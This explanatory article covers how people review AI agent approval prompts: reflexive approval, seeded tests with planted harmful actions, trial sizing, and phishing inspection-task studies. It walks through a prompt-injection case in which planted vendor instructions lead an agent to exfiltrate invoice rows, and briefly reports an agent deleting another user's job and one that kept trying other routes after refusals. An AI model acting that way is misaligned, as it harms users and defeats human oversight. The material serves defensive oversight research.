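# Attention-forcing checks for people who approve AI agent actions: do they reduce reflexive approval?

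## What an approval check asks of a human reviewer

In an approval check, an AI agent stops before an action and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. The check offers protection only if the person examines the action before clicking, and many people do not. One possible remedy is an attention-forcing task, which requires the person to complete a short exercise about the details of the action before approving it.

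*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is on the approved list and the file name is unremarkable. If the user glances at the request and approves it within two seconds, the auditor receives the data that the user wanted to hold back.

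### Agents, tool calls and approval prompts

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses "AI agent" to mean a system that combines a large language model with ordinary software so that it can call and run external tools. The language model only produces text, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains how that text turns into action. The model receives a description of the available tools and requests one by writing a structured instruction, the tool call, which might name a file and the address to send it to. A separate program called the harness carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call. A single session can go through hundreds of these cycles.

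The harness sits between the request and the action, so it can pause and ask someone first. The screen that shows the pending action is the approval prompt, and the person who answers it is the reviewer. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found such prompts in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*.

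Most approval prompts are brief. An example in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, shows a one-line description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (npm test) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The reviewer can choose no or one of three options that let the command run: yes, yes without being asked again about similar commands, or yes with a switch to automatic review. Some products show only a question about whether to allow the action, according to Wang and colleagues, while others show every changed line of a file.

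In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start by default in a mode where a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* page. Users still see approval prompts if they choose manual review or write a rule that requires a prompt.

### What the reviewer knows that the software does not

Software can check whether a tool is permitted or a recipient is on a list, but it has more trouble establishing what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues argue that people remain the only reliable source on their own intentions, and that better models will not fully change this, because the missing information is often not in the instructions. In their example, a user asks to delete all the temporary files in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works, which the command doesn't specify.

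Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internally recorded incident in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. There was nothing wrong with the command itself, but the job might have been someone else's. Anthropic calls this behavior overeager, meaning that the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would allow. It gives three other reasons for dangerous proposals: honest mistakes about what an action will affect, planted instructions like those in the invoice case, and a model pursuing a goal of its own.

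The reviewer's job is to compare the proposed action with the intended one. To do that, the reviewer has to attend to the detail that determines whether they match, know enough to see what the action would do, and have a clear idea of what should happen. Knowing what should happen is easiest for the person who set the task. Someone who approves actions on a colleague's behalf has to infer the intention from a ticket, a policy or the original request, and may get it wrong.

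### Why people approve actions that they should deny

Some reviewers approve agent actions reflexively, meaning without examining them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% said that they skim, and 20.6% said that they approve by default. These are self-reports, and the true rates of inattention may well be higher.

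Habituation and automation bias can both produce reflexive approval. Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt as it is repeated. A third of the practitioners in the same survey said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. Automation bias is a tendency to rely too heavily on what an automated system produces. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of this tendency. Either can occur without the other. For example, a new user who trusts the agent completely may approve the first request without reading it.

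Writers on agents often call the whole problem "approval fatigue." *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses the term for users who click approve reflexively because they see too many prompts, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Perplexity and Anthropic regard it as a core vulnerability. The term can obscure the difference between a person who has stopped reading and a person who reads and finds nothing wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, but that figure alone can't distinguish the two, because a careful reviewer will also approve nearly all the proposed actions if nearly all of them are fine.

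Other reviewers read the request but don't understand what they are approving. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or that could be made to do so. In 31 of them, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Some prompts showed a long chain of commands that was difficult to interpret. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. The invoice case has the same problem even if the reviewer reads every word of the request, because the screen doesn't show the fact that matters, which is where the contents of report.csv came from.

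Finally, some people understand the danger and accept it. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, a setting often called "YOLO mode". Zhong and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off: the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. (The reports come mostly from public bug trackers and social media, so the counts say little about how common each cause is among users in general.)

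Friction, meaning any pause or extra step that a designer adds before approval, should help most with people who do not look. It can help people who look without understanding only if it shows them the decisive fact in terms they can judge. Staring at "python3 setup.py" for ten seconds does not reveal what is in the script. Friction does little for people who have knowingly accepted the risk, and people who have turned prompts off will never see it. It may even lead more people to turn them off. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that constant clicking "kind of defeats the point of being faster", and a task that forces attention takes longer than a click.

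A developer who approves by default may be inattentive, or may have decided months ago that reading was not worth the time, and the two cases are hard to tell apart in practice. An extra step could regain an inattentive developer's attention but only annoy one who has chosen not to read.

### Warnings, delays, copying tasks and intent checks

Much of the thinking about friction comes from research on phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted sender to get people to open a malicious link or attachment. In *URL Inspection Tasks*, Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025) had users complete small tasks after clicking an emailed link and before reaching the website. The share of phishing emails that succeeded fell from 74% to 35%. According to the paper, to spot a false link a user must pay attention to the address, understand where it leads, and notice that this is not the expected place.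 The reviewer's job described above is similar.

Four kinds of friction are worth keeping apart. Applied to the request to send report.csv, they might look like this:

- A warning presents information and asks for confirmation: "This file will go to someone outside the company. Continue?"
- A delay makes the reviewer wait: the approve button stays grey for five seconds.
- A copying task has the reviewer reproduce or move something on the screen: "Type report.csv to approve."
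- An intent check asks what the reviewer meant to happen and compares the answer with the real action: "What should the auditor receive, summary totals or individual invoice rows?"

A reviewer can click through a warning without reading it, or ignore the screen during a delay. A copying task counts as attention-forcing because the reviewer has to look at the text, but they can still type "report.csv" correctly without considering what the file contains. As a comparison for their own task, Lain and colleagues built a similar one in which participants dragged the pieces of a web address back into place and could not get it wrong. The comparison was meant to separate the benefit of doing something from the benefit of checking one's intention.

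An intent check is also an attention-forcing task, but a wrong answer to it is useful. The reviewer in the invoice case would answer "summary totals", because that was the instruction. The software would find that the file holds individual rows and could show the mismatch before the file left the company. This works only if the question concerns the right detail and the software has a trustworthy record of what the file contains. Asking "Who should receive the file?" would have missed the problem, because the reviewer's answer, "the auditor", matches the actual recipient. An agent that has followed an attacker's instructions is a poor source for the record, so Hossain and colleagues built their approval system on a log of what the tools did rather than on the agent's description.

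A reviewer asked to type the recipient's address can simply copy it if the prompt displays it, but hiding the address makes the reviewer supply it from memory, which can reveal a discrepancy with the address in the agent's proposed action.

These tasks resemble CAPTCHAs, the puzzles with distorted letters or street photographs that websites use to tell people from automated programs, and Lain and colleagues describe theirs as "loosely inspired" by them. Both present a small challenge that the user must solve before continuing. But a CAPTCHA tests whether the user is human, which an approval prompt can normally assume, while these tasks test whether the reviewer knows what is about to happen. The question can therefore be one that a computer could answer easily, provided that the agent cannot answer it on the reviewer's behalf.

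### Unsafe and legitimate approval rates

Testing whether this friction works requires two measures. The unsafe approval rate is the percentage of actions reviewers approve among those they should deny. The legitimate approval rate is the percentage they approve among those they should approve. A good check brings the unsafe rate close to zero and keeps the legitimate rate close to 100%. Hossain and colleagues report both because an interface can lower the unsafe rate by making people reject everything.

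Consider 100 proposed actions, of which 10 should be denied and 90 approved, and four imaginary reviewers:

| Reviewer | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% (10 of 10) | 100% (90 of 90) | 90 |
| Denies everything | 0% (0 of 10) | 0% (0 of 90) | 10 |
| Flips a coin | 50% (5 of 10) | 50% (45 of 90) | 50 |
| Reads each request | 20% (2 of 10) | 90% (81 of 90) | 89 |

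The reviewer who denies everything has an unsafe approval rate of zero but makes the agent useless. The reviewer who flips a coin approves half of the harmful actions, which would look like a large improvement over approving everything if nobody counted the legitimate actions. Overall accuracy can't replace the two rates. Because harmful actions are a small part of the total, the reviewer who approves everything makes 90 correct decisions, one more than the reviewer who reads.

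The two rates also let us compare the harmful actions a check stops with the legitimate ones it blocks. Suppose a new task lowers the reading reviewer's approval rate from 20% to 10% for unsafe actions and from 90% to 80% for legitimate ones. Among these 100 actions, the task stops one more harmful action and blocks nine more legitimate ones. If the same 10 harmful actions were spread among 1,000, the task would still stop only one more harmful action but would block 99 more legitimate ones. That could still be worthwhile where the harm is permanent, as it was in 40% of the cases with known outcomes that Zhong and colleagues collected. It probably would not be for actions that anyone can undo in a minute.

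## Measure how many harmful actions reviewers approve

Reducing reflexive approval first requires finding out how common it is, and the easiest figure to get is the overall approval rate. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code's approval rate had reached 97% by August, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March 2026. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through permission prompts reflexively.

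That may well be right, but these rates can't establish it. A user can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while a single routine command gives them less to disagree with. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions. The people still answering prompts in August may also have differed from those in March, since others could have switched to automatic review by then.

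### Why an approval rate proves little

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful. A perfect reviewer denies those 5 and approves the other 995, for an approval rate of 99.5%. A second reviewer denies 3% of requests at random without reading them, and so approves 97% of all requests and, on average, 4.85 of the 5 harmful ones. Anyone comparing only the approval rates would conclude that the second reviewer was more careful.

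The overall rate is a weighted average of the two rates that matter:

approval rate = (harmful share × unsafe approval rate) + (legitimate share × legitimate approval rate)

When only 0.5% of requests are harmful, raising the unsafe approval rate from zero to 100% raises the overall approval rate by only half a percentage point. An overall rate of 97% could come from a reviewer who approves every harmful action and 97.0% of the legitimate ones, or from one who stops every harmful action and approves 97.5% of the legitimate ones. Collecting more approvals doesn't help without knowing which requests were harmful.

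### Signs of reflex in the logs

Logs usually hold more than the final decision, and some patterns in them make reflexive approval more likely:

- The reviewer answers before anyone could have read the request, or spends no longer on a long chain of commands than on a short one. Airport research offers a parallel: when threats are rare, people searching X-ray images look at fewer objects and decide faster that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.
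- The prompt offers a list of changed lines or the full command, and the reviewer approves without opening it.
- The reviewer is as quick to approve deleting a database as running a test.
- Answers get faster and denials rarer as a session goes on.
- The reviewer approves an action and then interrupts or undoes it within a minute.
- The reviewer denies a request, the agent tries another route to the same result, and the reviewer lets that one through. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that an agent carried on with a different approach after several refusals, and that they could no longer tell whether it respected the limit they had tried to set.
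- The reviewer gives the agent sweeping exemptions. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

These log patterns all have innocent explanations. An experienced developer recognizes "npm test" in half a second, and someone who gives an agent a broad exemption may have thought about it carefully. Long decision times don't prove attention either, because the reviewer may have left the desk. Logs also don't show when a careful reader approves a harmful action because the prompt left out the decisive fact. Log patterns are most useful for deciding which reviewers, tools and times of day to test first.

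### Anthropic's test with planted commands

Measuring this directly requires requests that someone already knows should be denied. Anthropic published such a test in the August post. It hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study. They are described as "paid professional testers" in the post, but as paid developers in a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

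Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), an unsafe approval rate of 86.4%. Anthropic's classifier, the model behind automatic review, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

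In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused a command that the classifier allowed. This implies that both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110. If these testers had reviewed everything the classifier let through, the number of commands caught would have risen only from 937 to 943.

Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. Habituation would produce this pattern, but part of the drop could arise because the testers who got through 50 prompts had been clicking quickly from the start.

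Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which suits a classifier designed to block destructive actions. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work, although knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so the 86.4% can't be compared with how often they approved legitimate ones. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He also points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands, and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about planted instructions.

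The same post compares real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

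Two smaller studies also measured how often people approve actions they should deny. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action allowed 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the request and 94.1% of those the task required. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests.

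| Study | Reviewers with an ordinary prompt | Harmful requests each reviewer saw | Unsafe approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 55.0% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |

The studies differ too much to compare directly. Even within Yan's study, approval ranged from 20.6% for posting publicly that the user was traveling to 88.2% for calling the airport to confirm a flight. Some participants may have considered that call helpful despite the instructions. But the study in which harmful requests were rarest had the highest approval rate, and there is good reason to expect that.

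### Why rare harmful requests are easier to miss

People miss rare targets more often than common ones. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, such as looking for a knife in an X-ray of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

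*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to measure how people search when targets become rare. People demanded much more evidence before reporting a target, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations in their criterion. Their sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger criterion shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

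A shift in the criterion moves the approval rates for harmful and legitimate actions in the same direction. A reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and no bias either way approves 16% of harmful actions and 84% of legitimate ones. If the criterion moves by 0.8 towards approval, the same reviewer approves 42% of harmful actions and 96% of legitimate ones. The reviewer can still tell harmful actions from legitimate ones just as well, but now needs a stronger reason to object.

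A laboratory study in which half the requests are harmful will therefore probably overstate how vigilant reviewers are at work. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this about their own study. It is uncertain how far the effect carries over from scanning images to reading commands, since the tasks differ and no study has varied the share of harmful agent actions while holding everything else constant.

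The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one research team tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. Those bursts also led people to report more targets that were not there. The failure of forced slowing gives reason to doubt that greying out an approve button for a few seconds would help much by itself.

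### How to run a seeded test

A seeded test measures reviewers during ordinary work by mixing harmless imitations of harmful actions, called seeded actions, into the real requests. Airports have long used a version called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the software inserts a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners get frequent feedback on whether they found the planted threats, and the system records their hit rates. At many airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below the minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

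A team that reviews agent actions could adapt the method as follows:

1. Collect harmful actions from the organization's own incidents and near misses. Have two people who know the systems decide independently whether each one should be denied, and drop any on which they disagree.
2. Write a legitimate twin for each harmful action that differs only in the decisive detail, such as the recipient or the contents of a file. Without twins, reviewers may learn to refuse a type of request instead of checking the detail.
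3. Show the seeded action in the normal approval prompt, but make sure that the harness cannot execute it whatever the reviewer answers. Keep the answer from the agent as well, since it might change its plan after a denial. If the seeded action took the place of a real request, present the real one afterwards.
4. Choose the moments at random, including late in long sessions, and record how many prompts came before each one.
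5. Tell the security team which actions are seeded, so that a reviewer who reports one doesn't set off a real investigation.
6. Record every seeded action and its outcome, including those that nobody answered.

The last step is easy to neglect. The US Congress's audit office had to recommend that the Transportation Security Administration collect complete results on its X-ray operators and analyze them nationally (GAO, 2016).

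Seeding harmful actions more often produces results sooner, but it also makes harmful requests less rare, which can improve the performance that the test is meant to measure. One seeded action in every 200 requests is a reasonable starting point. At that rate, a reviewer who answers 100 prompts a day would see about 10 seeded actions in four working weeks, and a team of 30 would produce 300 decisions. Those 300 decisions are enough to estimate the team's unsafe approval rate to within about 10 percentage points either way, but 10 per reviewer are far too few to rank individuals. For a reviewer who approves 5 of 10 seeded actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%.

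#### Keeping the plants believable

Reviewers may learn to recognize the planted actions. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from the airport where they worked, and the screeners considered 34% unrealistic. Some of the projected threats appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no attacker would leave them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the planted threats, but the researchers argue that such a figure probably overstates how many real threats they would catch.

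Only 8% of the images looked unrealistic when the software had placed the threat inside a piece of baggage, compared with 65% when it had placed the threat among loose items in a tray. The equivalent for agents would be to change one detail of a real request from the current task, because a stock command unrelated to the task will stand out. Seeded actions should also appear with the same formatting and delay as real ones. Before using a new batch, the team can ask a few people who will not take part to tell the seeded actions from real requests. If they do better than chance, the team should revise the batch.

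A shared library of planted harmful actions would spare each team from writing its own. As a precedent in aviation, the UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* page lists the approved set of fictional threat images for screening equipment. A library for agent actions would need regular replacement, because reviewers talk to each other and a planted action is no longer useful once they know about it.

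#### When to tell reviewers

Telling reviewers immediately that they missed a planted harmful action turns the test into training. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the ordinary trials. Scattering extra trials that contained a T and gave feedback through the task improved detection of the rare Ts in the ordinary trials. In another experiment, students searched for two different letters, and practice with one did not help them find the other. Training reviewers on planted file deletions might therefore do little to help them notice a wrong recipient.

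Feedback was not essential to the benefit. Becker and colleagues attribute most of it to the extra targets, which made targets seem more common, but they still recommend immediate feedback on misses. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial makes the low-prevalence effect worse, probably because it mostly confirms that nothing was there. Feedback on planted targets alone probably avoids this problem by reminding people that targets exist.

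A team that wants an accurate baseline should therefore keep the seeding rate low and withhold individual results until the measurement period ends. It should tell reviewers beforehand that there will be tests, but not when. In the debriefing, the team can show each reviewer the seeded actions they approved, the detail that made each one harmful, and whether the prompt displayed that detail. If it didn't, the team should fix the prompt.

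Debriefing may be useful in itself. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) exposed 303 people to agents that an attacker had compromised, without telling them the study concerned security. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. Of the participants who perceived risks, more than 90% said the experience had made them more cautious, though this was self-reported. Punishing reviewers for missing harmful actions would be a mistake, because a worried reviewer's safest response is to deny every action.

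### A trial of four prompts

A seeded test measures the current unsafe approval rate, but finding out whether a different prompt would lower it requires a randomized trial. None of the three studies in the table above tried a delay, a copying task or an intent check. A trial could randomly assign each reviewer to a plain prompt or to the same prompt with one of these three checks.

Everything else should stay the same, including the facts each version shows before the final decision. The intent check can hide the detail it asks about until the reviewer has answered, but must then reveal it. The delay should last about as long as the copying task takes in a pilot, so that extra time alone can't explain a difference between those two groups. The copying task and the intent check should concern the same detail, so that any remaining difference between their groups comes from asking people what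 they intended.

Participants also need an intention of their own to check the agent's actions against. In a laboratory, they might start by choosing what the agent should send and to whom, instead of reading someone else's instructions. Each participant should use only one version, because someone who has spent ten minutes answering questions about recipients may keep checking recipients after the questions stop.

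Yan's results varied widely, so a trial should use many different harmful actions. It could draw on a pool of 24, show each reviewer 6 of them and use the same pool for every version. Harmful requests should also be reasonably rare. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision with the conventional prompt took 16.3 seconds. At that pace, a session with 6 harmful requests among 120 (5%) would last about 33 minutes. A rate of 1% would require 600 requests and more than two and a half hours, so 5% is probably a sensible compromise for a laboratory. A seeded test at work can then check whether the result holds when harmful requests are rarer.

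The main outcome is the reviewer's final decision on each harmful action, after the intent check has revealed any mismatch. The trial should also report how often reviewers approve legitimate actions and the total time the check takes. Yan found that letting users write standing rules in advance cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but did not reliably save time overall once the time spent writing the rules was included.

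Researchers should preregister the main comparisons and exclusion rules, and assign people at random throughout. Yan stopped random assignment late in recruitment to fill one group, then had to repeat the analysis on the original sample to check that the result still held.

### How many reviewers a trial needs

Suppose the plain prompt has an unsafe approval rate of 55%, as in the study by Hossain and colleagues, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 35%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of unsafe decisions for each version is:

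n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.55 − 0.35)² ≈ 94

This formula treats every decision as independent, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance, from 0 for none to 1 for identical answers. If each reviewer makes m decisions about unsafe actions, researchers must multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × the correlation. With 6 decisions each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2. The trial then needs 188 decisions about unsafe actions for each version, which takes 32 reviewers, or 128 for all four versions.

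The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption that a pilot should check. Other assumptions lead to quite different numbers:

| Fall to detect | Unsafe decisions per reviewer | Correlation | Reviewers per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 35% | 6 | 0.2 | 32 |
| 55% to 35% | 6 | 0.4 | 47 |
| 55% to 35% | 12 | 0.2 | 26 |
| 55% to 35% | 1 | does not apply | 94 |
| 55% to 35%, corrected for three comparisons | 6 | 0.2 | 42 |
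| 45% to 35% | 6 | 0.2 | 125 |

Doubling the number of harmful requests per person saves only six reviewers per version, and it makes those requests less rare unless the session also gets longer. The correction for three comparisons applies if the researchers test each new prompt against the plain one, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. The last row matters most for judging intent checks. If copying alone reduced unsafe approvals to 45% and an intent check reduced them to 35%, a trial designed only to detect an improvement over the plain prompt would probably miss the difference between them.

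The analysis should account for differences among actions as well as among reviewers. Yan used mixed-effects models, as did Hossain and colleagues. These models estimate the effect of each version while allowing for some people being more lenient and some actions being more tempting to approve. The sample sizes above don't account for differences among actions, so they are minimums.

Showing that a check doesn't block too much legitimate work can take even more reviewers. The researchers first have to decide how large a loss they would tolerate. Yan set no such margin in advance and so could not claim that the designs were equivalent on required actions. If the legitimate approval rate is 92% and the researchers want to rule out a drop of 5 percentage points, they need about 463 independent decisions for each version. In a session of 120 requests, each reviewer makes 114 legitimate decisions.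 If decisions by the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.2, the trial needs 96 reviewers per version. With a correlation of 0.05, it needs 28. A trial with 32 reviewers per version could therefore be big enough to detect a large fall in unsafe approvals but too small to show whether the check had blocked too much legitimate work.

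## Choose a task that exposes a mistaken belief: the phishing experiments

Lain and colleagues ran the nearest existing equivalent of such a trial, on phishing. They compared their inspection tasks with an ordinary inbox, with a page that showed the link's address again and asked for confirmation, and with the dragging task that nobody could get wrong. The inspection tasks required participants to pick out the part of the address that identifies the website, which someone mistaken about where the link led could easily get wrong. These tasks stopped far more phishing than the other steps. Participants judged links, not agent actions, so any lesson for approval prompts is an inference from a similar problem.

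### Which part of an address identifies the website

In a web address such as drive.google.com/drive/folders, the domain, google.com, identifies the website. The word in front of it ("drive") is a subdomain, and everything after the first slash is the path. Whoever controls a domain can choose any subdomains and paths. An attacker who registers com-login.com can therefore create paypal.com-login.com, which has nothing to do with PayPal.

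In *Spot the phish by checking the pruned URL*, Volkamer, Renaud and Gerber call the domain the signal and the rest of the address noise. A familiar name at the start of the address is especially likely to fool people who are used to reading from left to right. Of their 411 participants, 46% did not check the address when they first decided whether to log in to a website.

Lain and colleagues used five kinds of false address. Here they are in simplified form, with PayPal as the target:

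| Where the false name is | Example | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Subdomain | paypal.com-login.com | The domain is com-login.com |
| Start of the domain | paypal-login.com | PayPal's domain has no "-login" |
| End of the domain | login-paypal.com | PayPal's domain has no "login-" |
| Path | secure-login.com/paypal.com | PayPal's name comes after the slash |
| Misspelt domain | paypai.com | An "i" has replaced the "l" |

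Someone who understands web addresses can spot a false subdomain or path without knowing anything about PayPal. Added words are harder to judge, because the reader has to know which domain PayPal uses. Close reading is enough to detect a misspelling, but people tend not to read familiar names closely.

### Three tasks with a possible wrong answer

Each of the three inspection tasks asked for the domain in a different way:

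- Click: the page listed possible domains in random order, and the participant clicked the right one. For paypal.com-login.com, the choices would include paypal.com and com-login.com.
- Highlight: the participant dragged the mouse across the domain within the full address and pressed a button to confirm.
- Retype: the participant typed the domain into a text box, much as Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues did with attractors in *Your Attention Please*, where changes to software dialogs drew attention to the most important information.

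Participants who answered wrongly saw a page showing the link's address next to their answer. They could then continue anyway, report the email or go back to the inbox. Someone who expected PayPal and typed "paypal.com" would learn here that the link led to com-login.com.

The tasks exposed a mistaken belief only when participants answered from what they expected to see, as many did. The tasks asked for the link's domain while the address was visible, so a participant who understood domains could copy "com-login.com" correctly and still go to the phishing site. The same task could therefore work as an intent check for one participant and a copying task for another.

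### The experiment

The main experiment had 1,573 participants in the United States. Another 1,100 took part in a longer follow-up or in German and Japanese versions, for a total of 2,673.

Participants played an employee of a fictitious company and worked through an inbox that looked like Microsoft Outlook. The researchers told them the study was testing a new interface for an email program. Participants were to mark emails without links as completed, click the link in emails that had one, and report anything suspicious. They had 15 minutes for 14 emails, 3 of which were phishing. The emails imitated real messages from services the participants already knew, such as Google Drive or FedEx. The researchers removed other clues from the phishing emails, so the address was the main way to detect them.

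The kind of false address in each phishing email was chosen at random. Each person in the inspection group was also randomly assigned one of three tasks, so that group was about three times as large as the others.

| Group | Participants | Phishing emails that succeeded | Legitimate links opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: ordinary inbox | 248 | 74.5% | 90.6% |
| Address shown again | 240 | 57.2% | 87.9% |
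| Dragging task | 269 | 61.0% | 89.4% |
| Inspection tasks | 816 | 35.0% | 82.1% |

According to the paper's conclusion, the tasks reduced successful phishing from 75% to 25%. The introduction instead gives 35%, which matches the main table.

Simply showing the address again lowered phishing success by 17.3 percentage points, or 44% of the total drop from the control group to the inspection group. A designer whose approval prompt hides the decisive detail should therefore display it before adding any task.

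### Activity alone did not help

The dragging task is the most important comparison for anyone designing a check. Participants in that group dragged the pieces of the address to a line in the center of the screen, then confirmed that they wanted to visit the site. The address was the decisive detail, but they could finish the task without forming a view of where the link led. They fell for slightly more phishing emails than people who only saw the address again, though the 3.8-point difference could easily be due to chance.

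Extra time doesn't explain the advantage of the inspection tasks either. Dragging and highlighting both used the mouse and took a median of 6 to 7 seconds. With the dragging task, 61.0% of phishing emails succeeded, compared with about 41% of those that led to a highlighting task. The second figure comes from adding up the participants' recorded actions. To highlight, participants had to decide which part of the address mattered, and they could get it wrong.

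General suspicion explains part of the inspection tasks' effect, since participants also opened a smaller share of the legitimate links. But the tasks also seem to have made participants better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones. A rough estimate of this sensitivity (d′) is 0.66 for the control group, 0.99 with the address shown again, 0.97 with dragging and 1.30 with the inspection tasks. If the control group had kept the same sensitivity but become suspicious enough to stop 65% of the phishing emails, as the inspection group did, it would have turned away about 39% of the legitimate links, compared with the inspection group's 18%.

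The comparison still does not isolate the effect of checking people's intentions. Unlike the dragging task, the inspection tasks made people think about how an address works, and a wrong answer brought up an extra page with another chance to stop. A cleaner experiment would give some participants a second confirmation page that didn't mention any mismatch. Even so, the result is good reason to doubt that typing "report.csv" before approving a file transfer would achieve much by itself.

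### Some people stopped during the task, others after a wrong answer

Lain and colleagues recorded what participants did at each stage. The click task appeared only on phishing links, so there are no figures for it on legitimate ones.

| What participants did | Click, phishing | Highlight, phishing | Retype, phishing | Highlight, legitimate | Retype, legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 24.9% | 23.8% | 16.3% | 54.6% | 67.7% |
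| Answered wrongly | 36.6% | 30.6% | 30.8% | 29.5% | 19.4% |
| Reported the email during the task | 28.6% | 33.3% | 43.2% | 11.1% | 8.0% |
| After a wrong answer, continued anyway | 36.1% | 57.1% | 45.4% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| After a wrong answer, reported the email | 46.1% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

(The remaining participants went back to the inbox, and some of them then tried again.)

A correct answer on a phishing link means the attack succeeded, because the participant named the attacker's domain and went there. About 500 of the 2,448 phishing emails in this group succeeded this way. About 360 more succeeded because the participant answered wrongly, saw the mismatch and continued anyway. Together these make up the 35.0% that succeeded.

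If there had been no mismatch page and everyone who answered wrongly had gone on to the website, up to 52% of the phishing emails would have succeeded, which is not much better than the 57.2% for showing the address again. On this rough calculation, most of the tasks' advantage over showing the address again came from revealing the mismatch. The click task depended most on the mismatch page. Without it, up to 61.5% of phishing emails would have succeeded, compared with about 38% in practice. With retyping, more of the benefit came earlier, since participants reported 43.2% of the phishing emails while still doing the task.

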